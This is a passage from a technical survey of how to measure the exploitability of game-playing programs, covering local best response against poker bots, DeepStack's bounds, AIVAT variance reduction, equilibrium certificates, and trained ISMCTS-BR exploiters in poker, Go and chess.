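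Lisý and Bowling point out a second drawback of early bets, which is that a large one may make the agent fold before it has put much money in. *DeepStack* adds that calling early lets the pot grow, which makes the agent's later mistakes more expensive. It also reports a test in which LBR could use the 56 bets only in the second round, and could only fold or call after that. LBR won 983 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, 1,227 from Slumbot and 847 from Act1, far less than when it could bet in the last two rounds. Most of LBR's profit against these programs seems to come from late bets in large pots.

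Waiting doesn't always help this much. Against Act1, it raised LBR's winnings only from 2,429 to 3,302 mbb/g, and neither paper explains why Act1 was different. Lisý and Bowling also tested LBR, limited to folding and calling, against two simple agents that ignore their cards. Waiting raised LBR's winnings from 7.1 to 16.2 big blinds per hand against an agent that calls half the time and otherwise makes a random raise. It cut them from 15.7 to 2.2 against an agent that picks any legal action at random. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) found in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* that waiting no longer helped against a newer version of Slumbot. A tester therefore has to try several settings and keep the best result.

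### Card abstraction or bet translation?

LBR can exploit two obvious weaknesses in these programs, their card abstraction and their translation of unfamiliar bets. Restricting LBR to bet sizes in the agent's abstraction helps separate the two, because the agent then never has to translate a bet and its losses must have another cause.

Under this restriction, LBR still won 4,743 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 and 4,789 from Hyperborean 2014. With the 56 bets, most of them unfamiliar to the agent, it won about 300 more from the 2013 version and slightly less from the 2014 version, a difference within the margin of error. So even against the 2013 version, LBR could win about 94% as much without causing any translation. Lisý and Bowling didn't know the exact betting abstractions of Slumbot and Act1, but programs of this kind almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets. With just those two,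 LBR won 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot and 2,597 from Act1.

The researchers conclude that card abstraction accounts for considerably more of the exploitability than betting abstraction. Stopping CFR too early could also contribute, but they consider this unlikely because recent competition programs were generally close to equilibrium in their abstract games. The CFR-BR experiments in limit hold'em raise a more serious doubt, because a different solution of the same card abstraction was less than half as exploitable. Some of the loss blamed on card abstraction may likewise come from the particular abstract equilibrium that CFR found, and a developer might reduce that part without distinguishing any more hands.

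For comparison, a fifth program uses no card abstraction, but its betting abstraction has only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it plays with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. Even so, *DeepStack* reports that it takes up almost 2 terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to solve. An exact best response limited to the same bets wins only 90 mbb/g against it, and LBR loses to it with those bets. Without card abstraction, the losses of several thousand mbb/g almost disappear, as long as the opponent uses only the bets in the program's abstraction.

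However, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g from this program when it used the 56 bets, which include unfamiliar sizes, in the last two rounds. A minimum bet, an all-in bet and bets of two, four and eight times the pot were enough to win 1,849. These results are for hard translation, which always maps a given bet to the same abstract one. Soft translation, which picks at random between neighboring sizes, reduced the loss from 2,403 to 1,981 ± 224.

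Schmid attributes LBR's success against abstraction-based programs in general to translation. If a program has to treat a bet of 12,000 chips as 10,000 or 15,000, it can't correctly work out whether the pot odds justify a call. This explains the results for the program without card abstraction, but not why the two Hyperboreans lost to bets from their own abstractions. Translation probably matters most once card abstraction is no longer the bigger weakness.

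Developers could not easily fix both problems at once, because distinguishing more hands takes memory that could otherwise hold more bet sizes, and a program with fewer bet sizes has to translate its opponent's bets more often. Lisý and Bowling concluded that getting close to an equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would take a fundamentally different approach.

### The untested winner and later uses of LBR

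Nobody used LBR on the winner of the 2016 competition, Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8. Lisý and Bowling asked the developers of all three top programs to help, but only those of Slumbot and Act1 could do so before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected the winner to be highly exploitable as well, because its developers had used purification to fit the competition's disk space limit. A purified strategy always plays its most likely action instead of mixing.

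*PokaiTrainer* (2026) shows how much purification can increase exploitability in a different game, the tournament format of Pokémon, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. In the small part of the game that the agent solves before each move, a best response gained 0.117 per decision when the agent always played its most likely action, but only 0.0004 when it used its full mixed strategy. This makes Lisý and Bowling's expectation more plausible, but it doesn't show how exploitable Baby Tartanian8 was.

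The same work adapts LBR to Pokémon. At every decision, the opponent receives the agent's strategy and picks the best reply according to the agent's own payoff table. Where the agent has no such table, as when choosing a team, the opponent copies the agent. If the opponent wins more than half its games, the agent is exploitable. One version of the agent, which used a tree search that doesn't aim for an equilibrium, won about half its games against a set of fixed opponents but lost to the LBR opponent.

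Milec and colleagues generalized LBR by replacing its assumption that nobody bets again with an estimate of what each player would earn if both played rationally from that point on. Their version can also look several actions ahead. Against the newer Slumbot, it won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g with the pot and all-in menu, compared with 1,388 ± 150 for LBR and 1,259 for the trained opponent of Timbers and colleagues. In small games, longer searches usually found more exploitability, but not always. The method is still somewhat greedy even when it looks further ahead, because exploiting an early mistake can lead it away from a part of the game where the agent makes a much bigger one.

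The original LBR is still a common test for hold'em programs. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) used it, along with matches against Slumbot, to track a no-limit program over four days of training, though LBR lost heavily to the final version.

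## What a low lower bound does and does not show

A high lower bound proves that an agent is weak, because a legal opponent really did win that much. A low one is harder to read. For any opponent,

exploitability = the opponent's average winnings + how far the opponent falls short of a best response

and a test measures only the first term. When LBR lost heavily to the no-limit program of Kubíček and colleagues, the program may have played well, LBR may have played badly, or both. As a bound, a loss is empty, since exploitability can't be below zero anyway.

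### How far LBR can fall short

The second term is known for Lisý and Bowling's program without card abstraction. An exact best response limited to pot-sized and all-in bets wins 90 mbb/g from it. LBR, using those bets in the last two rounds, lost 536 ± 87 mbb/g, which is 626 worse than the best response and only about 200 better than folding every hand.

The 90 mbb/g figure is also misleading, because it limits only what opponents can win with those bets. With the 56 bets, LBR won 2,403 mbb/g when it used them only in the last two rounds and 1,607 even when it used them from the start, so a developer who tested only the program's own bets would have missed this weakness.

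LBR can miss even a severe weakness. An agent that always calls can lose 50 big blinds a hand, 67 times as much as one that always folds. LBR won most of that amount when it could bet, but exactly 0 when it could not, because both players then check or call every hand to the end.

Whether LBR wins more by waiting can depend on which actions it can choose from, even against the same agent. Against the agent that picks legal actions at random, waiting until the third round reduced LBR's winnings when it could only fold or call. When it could also bet the pot or go all-in, waiting raised its winnings from 39.1 to 80.7 big blinds a hand.

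### DeepStack against LBR

LBR's best-known failure was against DeepStack. The programs LBR had beaten computed a complete strategy in advance, but DeepStack uses a form of CFR to solve a small game each time it has to act. This game starts from the actual pot and public cards, so DeepStack never has to translate an opponent's bet. In the first two betting rounds, the game stops at the end of the round, and a neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth from there. In the last two, the game runs to the end of the hand. Each solution covers every hand DeepStack could hold, so LBR can still track its range.

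*DeepStack* reports four tests. The table shows LBR's winnings in mbb/g next to its results against the program without card abstraction. That program played with stacks half as large.

| What LBR could do | DeepStack | Program without card abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | −428 ± 87 | −424 ± 37 |
| Call in rounds 1–2, then also fold, bet the pot or go all-in | −383 ± 219 | −536 ± 87 |
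| Call in rounds 1–2, then use the 56 bets | −775 ± 255 | 2,403 ± 87 |
| Call in round 1, use the 56 bets in round 2, then fold or call | −602 ± 214 | 1,008 ± 68 |

The first two rows are very weak evidence about DeepStack, because a program that can lose at least 2,403 mbb/g scored about the same. The last two rows provide the evidence, since LBR won large amounts from that program but lost heavily to DeepStack. The developers aimed the last test at the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its network.

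LBR was a poor opponent in the third row, losing about as much as it would have by folding every hand. A best response would at least break even, so it would do at least 775 mbb/g better than LBR did, subject to sampling error.

The developers also varied the set of bets that DeepStack considers for itself and had LBR play 10,000 hands against each version. LBR lost 479 mbb/g against the smallest set, 383 against the standard one and 406 against the largest. The margins of error were around 220, too wide to rank the three.

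The results support the DeepStack article's conclusion that either finding DeepStack's weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search, or DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than the earlier programs. The abstract goes further, claiming that the approach produces strategies that are harder to exploit than those of earlier approaches. This is true if "harder" means that the method that won over 3,000 mbb/g from each of the competition programs won nothing from DeepStack. But the results don't show that DeepStack is less exploitable, because nobody knows how much a best response would win from it.

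Still, LBR found large losses in every abstraction-based program that Lisý and Bowling tried it on, so its failure against DeepStack means that DeepStack probably doesn't have the same weaknesses to the same degree. DeepStack's weaknesses are more likely to come from errors in its network's estimates or from bets that its lookahead leaves out. Exploiting those might take a plan that spans several rounds, but LBR looks only one action ahead. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit programs, uses LBR alongside an opponent trained to beat the agent under test.

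### Separating skill from luck

LBR's winnings are estimated from a limited number of hands, so luck can make the lower bound too high or too low, whereas a poor search can only make it too low. Luck doesn't explain LBR's failure against DeepStack, since all four confidence intervals lie entirely below zero, but it matters much more when results are close.

Results in no-limit poker are especially noisy. DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals and won 492 ± 220 mbb/g. That margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds a hand, compared with 5 in limit poker. Narrowing it to ±50 mbb/g, which is the win rate a strong professional hopes for, would take about 870,000 hands. In 2015, professionals beat a program called Claudico by 91 mbb/g, but 80,000 hands were too few to rule out luck.

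One of Lisý and Bowling's remedies is to play every deal twice with the seats swapped. This removes only part of the luck, because the two hands can still play out differently if the players act differently.

AIVAT, the method DeepStack's developers used, removes much more. It starts from an estimate of how much each hand is worth in each public state. Whenever a card is dealt, AIVAT takes the estimated value after that card, subtracts the average over all cards that could have come, and deducts the difference from the player's result.

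Suppose the last card makes a player's position worth 30 big blinds with probability 0.2 and −5 otherwise, for an average of 2. The correction subtracts 28 from the result after the good card and adds 7 after any other. If the player then wins 32 big blinds in the first case and loses 6 in the second, the corrected results are 4 and 1. The average is 1.6 with or without the correction, but the correction reduces the gap between the two outcomes from 38 big blinds to 3.

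AIVAT's corrections average to zero even if the estimates are wrong, so bad estimates make it less effective but don't bias it. It makes the same kind of correction for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. Schmid, one of its inventors, notes that it works for any game, not just poker.

In the match against the professionals, AIVAT changed the result from 492 ± 220 to 486 ± 40 mbb/g. Getting such a narrow interval without it would have taken about 30 times as many hands. One of the players, Martin Sturc, won chips from DeepStack at a rate of 515 ± 575 mbb/g over 3,000 hands. Taken at face value, that rate would have been a lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability. With AIVAT, the estimate had DeepStack ahead of him by 70 ± 119 mbb/g.

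Neither method makes the opponent stronger. Reducing noise gives a more precise estimate of how much local best response (LBR) wins, but an exact best response may still win far more.

### Upper bounds from regret

An upper bound has to hold against every possible opponent, so no set of matches can provide one. It has to come from how the strategy was computed or from an analysis of the game tree.

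CFR has a guarantee of this kind. As in the bound for CFR-BR, the error after T iterations is at most on the order of

Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T

Even without abstraction, this bound is extremely loose. In limit hold'em, a player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds, so Δ, the range of payoffs, is 48. There are 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets after merging equivalent hands, with at most three actions at each. For 1,579 iterations, the number used to produce Cepheus, the formula gives a bound of more than 10¹³ big blinds per game. The exact calculation gave Cepheus an exploitability of about 0.001 big blinds per game.

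The formula is so pessimistic because it adds up the worst possible regret at every information set, as if the solver had made the worst errors everywhere. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) points out a similar problem with solvers that sample the game. The guarantees for these solvers give no useful bound unless the solver visits at least as many information sets as the game contains, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em.

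### DeepStack's theorem

The DeepStack paper proves an upper bound on exploitability for programs that solve the game as they play. Such a program's solutions must be consistent with one another, or an opponent could profit from the switch between them. The program therefore remembers its own range and, for each hand the opponent may hold, a limit on what the opponent can expect to win. In the next small game it solves, the opponent may take this amount instead of playing on, which pushes the solver towards strategies that don't give the opponent more.

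Two kinds of error remain: the solver stops after T iterations, and the network's estimates are off by some amount, ε. After d further solutions, the exploitability is at most

(d + 1) × k / √T + (2d + 1) × j × ε

where k and j are constants that depend on the game and on where the lookahead stops. The bound falls to zero as the solver runs longer and the network improves. But the program that played the professionals did not meet the theorem's conditions:

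- **The network's error must have a known limit.** ε has to cover the total error over all the opponent's hands, in every situation where the solver consults the network. The developers measured only average losses on randomly generated test situations, 0.026 of the pot for one network and 0.034 for the other.
- **The lookahead must include every legal action.** DeepStack considers folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bets, which lets it find a solution in under five seconds. The article acknowledges that this voids the guarantee.
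- **The limits must come from a best response.** The theorem uses what a best-responding opponent could win against the previous solution. DeepStack uses what the opponent wins in the solution itself. This made strategies less exploitable in tests on smaller games, but there is no proof that it is sound.

Meeting these conditions still wouldn't give a useful figure. In the proof, j is the number of subgames that begin where the lookahead stops. There are 22,100 possible sets of three public cards after the first betting round, so the formula multiplies the network's error by at least that much.

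The shortcuts may do little harm in practice. The developers took 100 random situations from the last betting round and compared small lookaheads with a more thorough solution that used nine bet sizes and four times as many iterations. With only pot-sized and all-in bets, the total error in the hand values was 25.5 mbb/g. With all nine sizes but no extra iterations, it was 18.1. With only half-pot and all-in bets, it was 58.2, so the choice of bets matters more than their number. But these are errors in a sample of situations, and they don't put an upper bound on what an opponent could win over a whole hand.

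LBR and the theorem therefore show only that DeepStack's exploitability is between 0 and 200,000 mbb/g, the most a player can lose with a stack of 200 big blinds. Nobody expects it to be near the top of that range, but that expectation is based on DeepStack's design and results, not on a proof.

Later search programs have the same gap. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe ReBeL, which trains its network on situations from its own play instead of random ones. They prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, and show that it comes close to one in Liar's Dice and beat a top professional at no-limit hold'em. But we can't tell from the proof how exploitable a particular network is after a finite amount of training, and the result in Liar's Dice may not carry over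 to hold'em.

### Certificates for partly explored games

Zhang and Sandholm found a way to prove an upper bound without examining the whole game. Their method explores part of the tree and replaces each unexplored branch with the lowest and highest payoffs that could occur there. Let x and y be the strategies of players 1 and 2. The bound is then

NashConv ≤ β(y) − α(x)

Here β(y) is the most player 1 could win against y if every unexplored branch turned out as well as possible for player 1, and α(x) is the least player 1 could win with x if every such branch turned out as badly as possible. Computing both requires best responses only in the explored part of the game and takes time proportional to the size of that part. The explored part and the two strategies form a certificate, and the bound holds regardless of what the unexplored part contains.

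An unexplored branch matters little if the agent's strategy rarely lets play reach it. Suppose the payoffs in a branch lie between −10 and 10, and an opponent can reach it at most 1% of the time. Leaving it unexplored can then change the estimate of a best response's winnings by at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

To find a certificate, the algorithm begins with only the starting position. It solves the explored part of the game twice, once with the highest payoffs in the unexplored branches and once with the lowest. It then explores the branches that the two players would enter if both were optimistic about them, and repeats. When the players would no longer enter any unexplored branches, it has found an exact equilibrium, with a proven NashConv of zero. The algorithm uses linear programming because CFR usually leaves some probability on every action, which would make many more branches relevant.

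The table shows how much of each game the algorithm explored to find an exact equilibrium, and how much of the game the certificate still needed after the researchers removed the unnecessary parts.

| Game | Game states | Explored | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-card Goofspiel, with all bids visible | 2.0 million | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 6-card Goofspiel | 2.0 million | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| 5-card Goofspiel, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% | 16.3% |
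| Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The Leduc game had no limit on the number of raises, so it was infinite. The algorithm never needed to search beyond 12 consecutive raises, and the size in the table counts only the part of the game up to that point.

In perfect-information games with a regular structure and no chance events, the number of states in the certificate grows with the square root of the number of states in the game. Games with hidden information may have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of repeated matching pennies, in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails and only one of them learns the other's choice after each round. Even an approximate certificate for this game has to contain almost the entire game.

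The first method assumes that the algorithm can explore the tree at any point and knows the probabilities of chance events. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020), gives a method that needs only a simulator that plays complete games. It estimates the probabilities from the games played and widens the payoff limits to allow for sampling error, so the bound holds with high probability rather than with certainty. As the number of games T grows, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log T / T), and the paper proves that no method can do better in general.

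In tests on 4-card Goofspiel, which has 54,421 game states, and a version of Leduc with 166,366, the method found a meaningful bound in fewer plays than each game has states. "Meaningful" is a modest standard here, because the bound only has to be smaller than the largest possible difference in payoffs, which is 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc.

These methods are far from practical for the games that LBR is used on. Even if the square-root rule held for the large no-limit game, a certificate would contain about 10⁸² states. The algorithms also choose the strategies they certify, whereas a developer who wants an upper bound for an existing program needs a small certificate for that program's strategy. Zhang and Sandholm list better ways of finding such certificates as an open problem.

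## Training a best response with reinforcement learning

LBR looks only one action ahead and depends on a rule of thumb for poker, so it misses plans that span several decisions and doesn't work in other games. Researchers can avoid both limits by training an opponent with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from the rewards it earns. They freeze the agent under test, called the victim, and train a new program, called an exploiter or adversary, to win as much as possible against it. As with LBR, the exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

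### From two players to one

When two programs train against each other, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, which is why self-play can go round in circles. A frozen victim never changes. Suppose the exploiter takes action a at information set I. Chance events and the victim's moves then lead to the exploiter's next decision, at information set I′, with probability

P(I′ | I, a) = Σ Pr(h | I) × Pr(I′ | h, a)

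The sum runs over the game states h in I. The first factor is the probability of each state given the victim's strategy, and the second accounts for everything that happens between h and I′. Neither factor changes as the exploiter learns, so the game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in a world with fixed probabilities.

Let Q(I, a) be the most the exploiter can earn on average after taking action a at I. Then

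Q(I, a) = Σ P(I′ | I, a) × max Q(I′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available at I′. If the game ends instead, the payoff replaces the maximum. A strategy that always picks the action with the highest Q is optimal in the single-player problem, and it is also a best response to the victim. The exact calculation solves these equations by walking through the whole game tree. Reinforcement learning estimates the solution from sampled games and uses a neural network to generalise to situations that it hasn't met.

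In the earlier betting example, if the agent bluffs with 80% of its losing hands, 5/9 of its bets come from winning hands and 4/9 are bluffs. An exploiter that calls loses 1 chip against a winning hand and wins 2 against a bluff, for an average gain of 1/3 of a chip. By calling many times, it can learn that calling beats folding without being told how often the agent bluffs.

Timbers and colleagues use trained exploiters to define approximate NashConv. If t(s₁) and t(s₂) are strategies trained against the victim's two seats, then

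ApproximateNashConv(s) = u₂(s₁, t(s₁)) + u₁(t(s₂), s₂)

This is the formula for NashConv with trained opponents in place of exact best responses. Half of this value is the approximate exploitability, which equals the true exploitability only if the trained opponents get as high a payoff as exact best responses would.

Unlike NashConv, the approximate version can be negative. A copy of the victim would break even against the victim over the two seats, so a negative value means the exploiter did worse than a copy would have.

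### How ISMCTS-BR works

Timbers and colleagues call their training method ISMCTS-BR, short for information set Monte Carlo tree search best response. It combines AlphaZero's search and training with the exact range that LBR uses. Before each of its moves, the exploiter runs many simulations, each with four steps:

1. **Sample the hidden information.** The exploiter draws a game state from the exact probabilities given the victim's strategy and everything the exploiter has observed. In poker, this means drawing a hand from the victim's range.
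2. **Play forward.** At its own decisions, the exploiter picks an action in the same way as AlphaZero's search. At the victim's decisions, it uses the victim's own strategy.
3. **Evaluate the result.** If the game ends, the simulation returns the payoff. If play reaches a situation that is not yet in the search tree, the exploiter adds it and takes an estimate of its value from the network.
4. **Update the tree.** The exploiter adds the result to its statistics for the decisions along the path.

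After running its simulations, the exploiter chooses a move according to how often it tried each one in them. It keeps statistics for each information set rather than each game state, so it can't fit its play to cards it isn't allowed to see.

After each game, the network learns from the search and the outcome by minimising

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual payoff and v is the network's prediction of it. For each action a, π(a) is the share of simulations that tried it, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. AlphaZero uses the same training rule, but on games against itself rather than against a fixed victim.

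### Why the exact probabilities matter

Standard information set tree search does not weight hidden states by how likely the opponent's observed actions would be in each state. Timbers and colleagues note that it can still beat simple agents but does not approach a best response, even with unlimited search.

Suppose the agent in the betting example bluffs with only 20% of its losing hands. Five-sixths of its bets then come from winning hands, so calling loses half a chip on average and the exploiter should fold. A search that treated the two hands as equally likely would value calling at 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and would call every time. The exploiter would then earn 0.10 a game, while a best response earns 0.40. Because 0.10 is below the game value of 0.25, a tester would not see that the agent has a weakness.

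To compute the exact probabilities, the program has to list every hidden state the victim could be in, which also limits where the method works. Listing them is easy in hold'em, where a player has at most 1,326 possible hands. Go and chess have no hidden states, so the method becomes ordinary tree search. But Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, estimate that a player in the tournament format of Pokémon may face at least 10⁵⁸ possible states at once, far more than any computer could store.

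ISMCTS-BR also needs the victim's action probabilities. If the victim is slow to respond, the tester can train a network to imitate it and use the imitation in the search. If the victim reveals only its chosen action, the tester can query it repeatedly to estimate the probabilities. Errors in these estimates make the exploiter weaker, but the bound remains valid as long as the final score comes from games against the real victim.

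### Tests against known answers

Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on victims whose exploitability was known. The table shows its winnings against five simple poker players as a percentage of what an exact best response would win.

| Game | Random actions | Always fold | Always raise | Half call, half raise | Always call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
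| Limit hold'em | 90 | 100 | 89 | 94 | 97 |
| No-limit hold'em, pot-sized and all-in bets only | – | 100 | at least 77 | at least 95 | 99 |

Two of the no-limit figures are minimums because the exact values are unknown. The researchers divided by 50 big blinds a hand, which is about what a best response wins from a player who always calls and an upper limit on what it wins from the other two players.

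ISMCTS-BR was also tested against a random player in other games. It won 95% to 97% of the maximum in small versions of Goofspiel, 96% to 99% in Scotland Yard, a board game about chasing a hidden fugitive, and 100% in Go and Connect Four, but only 90% in chess. An early version of the work reports that about 10% of the chess games were draws.

These victims play the same way regardless of their cards, so the researchers also tested strategies that CFR+ had trained for only ten iterations, few enough to leave clear weaknesses. ISMCTS-BR won between 94.9% and 99.9% of the maximum in three Goofspiel games and four small Scotland Yard maps. With longer CFR+ training, ISMCTS-BR's results stayed close to the exact values, but the percentages became less informative because even a small error is a large fraction of an exploitability near zero.

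In the early version by Timbers and colleagues, the exploiter won 99.6% of the maximum against random play in Leduc when it stored its estimates in a table, but 86% when it used a neural network. The search therefore worked almost perfectly in this case, and the network's approximations caused most of the shortfall.

The two versions also show how much the result depends on the exploiter's design and training. The victims in limit hold'em were the same in both, but the exploiter's share of the maximum against a player who always calls rose from 69% in the early version to 97% in the conference version. Against random play, it fell from 99% to 90%.

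### Comparison with local best response

Timbers and colleagues ran both methods on the same simple players in limit hold'em. The figures are NashConv, or lower bounds on it, in mbb/g, so they are twice the exploitability.

| Victim | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random actions | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

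LBR did slightly better against the player who always calls because that player acts exactly as LBR assumes. It did much worse against the player who acts at random, where its assumption about later play is wrong. In no-limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds a hand from the player who calls or raises with equal chance, while the best published LBR result was 24.4.

Slumbot 2016 was a harder test. The researchers used a reconstruction that combined data files from its developer, Eric Jackson, with newer code and the settings he thought were closest to the original. ISMCTS-BR could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in, and it won 1,259 mbb/g. That was more than the 522 and 763 that LBR had won from the original program when it could choose freely in every round, but far less than the roughly 4,000 it won when it could choose freely only from the third round on.

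ISMCTS-BR could also have learned to wait, because it had the same four actions as LBR in its best result. If the reconstruction plays like the original, ISMCTS-BR won less than a third as much as LBR, a much simpler opponent helped by one hand-written rule. High scores against simple players therefore don't guarantee that the method will come close to a best response against a strong program.

Timbers and colleagues conclude that such hand-tuning was important to LBR's results. Waiting may be hard to learn because its benefit comes only several decisions later, in large pots whose results vary widely. The exploiter has to discover the rule from these noisy results, though a poker player could suggest it in a minute.

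However, the comparison involves two different victims. The newer Slumbot that Milec and colleagues tested lost far less to LBR, and LBR no longer gained by waiting. If the reconstruction behaved more like that program, ISMCTS-BR may have missed much less. Running LBR on the reconstruction would have shown which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report doing so. Either way, a tester with access to a poker program should run both methods and keep the higher bound.

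### A scoring exploit in Go and a failure in chess

For the early version, the researchers trained their own AlphaZero programs for Go and chess. The Go program's network, without any search, won every test game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploiter learned to beat the Go program reliably, even when the program searched before each move.

The exploiter won through a weakness in how AlphaZero handled the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then remove dead stones, those that could not escape capture, before counting the score. Most Go software leaves these stones on the board and counts them as alive, so a player has to capture them before passing. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full and then passed. AlphaZero, which had predicted a win until then, also passed and lost the count, though it would have won under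 human scoring.

Search did not prevent the mistake because AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low probability, so the search hardly considered it until the end. When it did, the network wrongly rated passing as a certain win. In one game, further search lowered that estimate to 0.23 (0 is a loss and 1 is a win). But AlphaZero chooses moves by how often it has searched them, and by then it had searched passing so often that it passed anyway. The researchers' best guess is that such boards had come up only at the start of training and the program had since forgotten how they end.

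This is a real weakness under the rules of the test, so it counts towards exploitability. But it is weak evidence of how the program would do under human scoring, and no evidence of whether an opponent could outplay it in a fight over territory. To find out, a tester has to change the rules or repair the weakness, then train a new exploiter.

In chess, the exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. The researchers believe it failed because it started with a random network and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. Three runs gave similar results.

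The chess program was not especially strong. With search, it could beat the Stockfish engine at level 5 but not at higher levels, so an ordinary engine was probably a better exploiter than the trained one. Even a copy of the victim would have broken even. The researchers suggest starting the exploiter from a network trained to predict the victim's games against itself, so that it has some knowledge of the game before its first win.

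### Go with a curriculum

MSE and TD25, the two Go programs mentioned earlier whose match and exploiter results disagreed, come from the conference version. MSE trained its value network to predict the final result, as the original AlphaZero did, while TD25 trained it to predict the network's own estimate 25 steps later. TD25 won about 77% of their games. Both ran 800 simulations before each move, but the exploiter's search used only the victim's policy network to predict the victim's moves. Running the victim's full search inside every simulation would have multiplied the computation by hundreds.

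After equal training, the exploiter won roughly 40% of its games against TD25 and 20% against MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the loser of the match was the less exploitable program. These win rates are weak evidence for that. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes black equally often, an opponent with win rate w gives the bound

exploitability ≥ 2w − 1

This is negative for both exploiters, so neither result shows any exploitability. The match result gives a better bound, because TD25 is a legal opponent for MSE and won about 77% of the time. This puts MSE's exploitability at 0.53 or more, ignoring sampling error. The proven lower bound is therefore higher for MSE, even though the exploiters won more often against TD25. Their higher win rate shows that TD25 was easier to learn to beat with this method and amount of training.

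The researchers then used a curriculum to give the exploiter early wins. The exploiter first trained against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then the same network continued training against AlphaZero with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This addresses the problem seen in chess, because a new exploiter can occasionally beat the weakest victim.

The text of the conference paper reports that the curriculum brought results to around 90%, but it doesn't give the victim's search budget. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) read the paper's chart as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The 65% is therefore the figure to compare with the earlier 20% and 40%. It implies an exploitability of at least 0.30 for the program with its full search, while the 90% implies at least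 0.80 for the program without search.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the AlphaZero program with 800 simulations plays at least at the level of a top-200 professional and may be superhuman. If that estimate is right, an exploiter beat a very strong Go program in about two-thirds of games. The conference paper doesn't describe how the exploiter won, so it may or may not have used the scoring trick from the early version.

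### Learning curves as a measure of difficulty

Besides a final score, training an exploiter produces a learning curve, which plots winnings against training time and shows how hard the victim's weakness was to find. The curve is particularly useful in Go and chess, where exploitability alone can't distinguish strong programs from weak ones.

The two almost equally exploitable Leduc players mentioned earlier show why the curves differ. Against the player who always folds, the exploiter only has to learn that any bet wins the pot, whatever card it holds. The CFR+ player reacts to its cards and to the betting, so the exploiter has to learn different replies for different situations, which takes more training.

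In the early Go experiments, the exploiter took significantly longer to find a winning strategy when AlphaZero searched more. It eventually found one at every search budget, so a table of final win rates would have hidden much of the benefit of searching.

A learning curve also depends on the exploiter. The chess exploiter's failure reflected its random starting network more than the victim's strength, and a curriculum can turn a flat curve into a rising one. A comparison between victims is fair only if the exploiters have the same design, starting point and amount of training. With a curriculum, that amount should include all the earlier stages, since the last stage starts from a network already trained to beat weaker versions of the victim.

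Wang and colleagues, who trained an exploiter against KataGo, had another reason to track its training and computing time. With enough of both, a tester could train a stronger all-round player, which would beat the victim without exposing any particular flaw. The bound would still be valid, but a developer learns more from an exploiter that needs little of either and loses to players the victim can beat. Timbers and colleagues add that recorded games against an exploiter can help developers find the positions their program misplays.

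### The cost of training

Each experiment in the conference version used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and 4 to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps with 2,048 positions each, or about 205 million positions in total. The early version ran for one day, with 64 chips playing and 4 training. Needing this much hardware limits how many versions of a program a developer can test and how often anyone can repeat a run to see how much the result depends on luck.

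In small games, training a best response wastes computation. The early version reports that ISMCTS-BR took 150 seconds for a Leduc strategy, 5 million times as long as the 30 microseconds needed for an exact best response. The researchers saw no strong argument for training an exploiter where an exact calculation is feasible, and they still recommended LBR for poker. The library from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* has since made exact calculation practical for several larger games.

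For programs that search during play, training an exploiter may take less computation than calculating an exact best response, even in a medium-sized game. The exact calculation requires the program's strategy at every information set, while training requires only the moves that come up in the exploiter's games and simulations.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes an alternative search method that doesn't require training an exploiter against the victim first. If the victim's strategy is known and fixed throughout the game, one backward pass through a limited search tree finds the best reply within that tree. The search can also start from only those game states that the exploiter can't rule out. Milec and colleagues' earlier method had to solve each tree with many rounds of CFR because it assumed that the victim would play rationally beyond where the search stopped.

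### Simpler exploiters

Many researchers leave out the tree search and train an exploiter with a general-purpose learning method. The exploiter only has to play games against the victim and doesn't need the victim's action probabilities or a list of hidden states, so it also works where ISMCTS-BR would run out of memory. However, it has to learn from experience what ISMCTS-BR can calculate.

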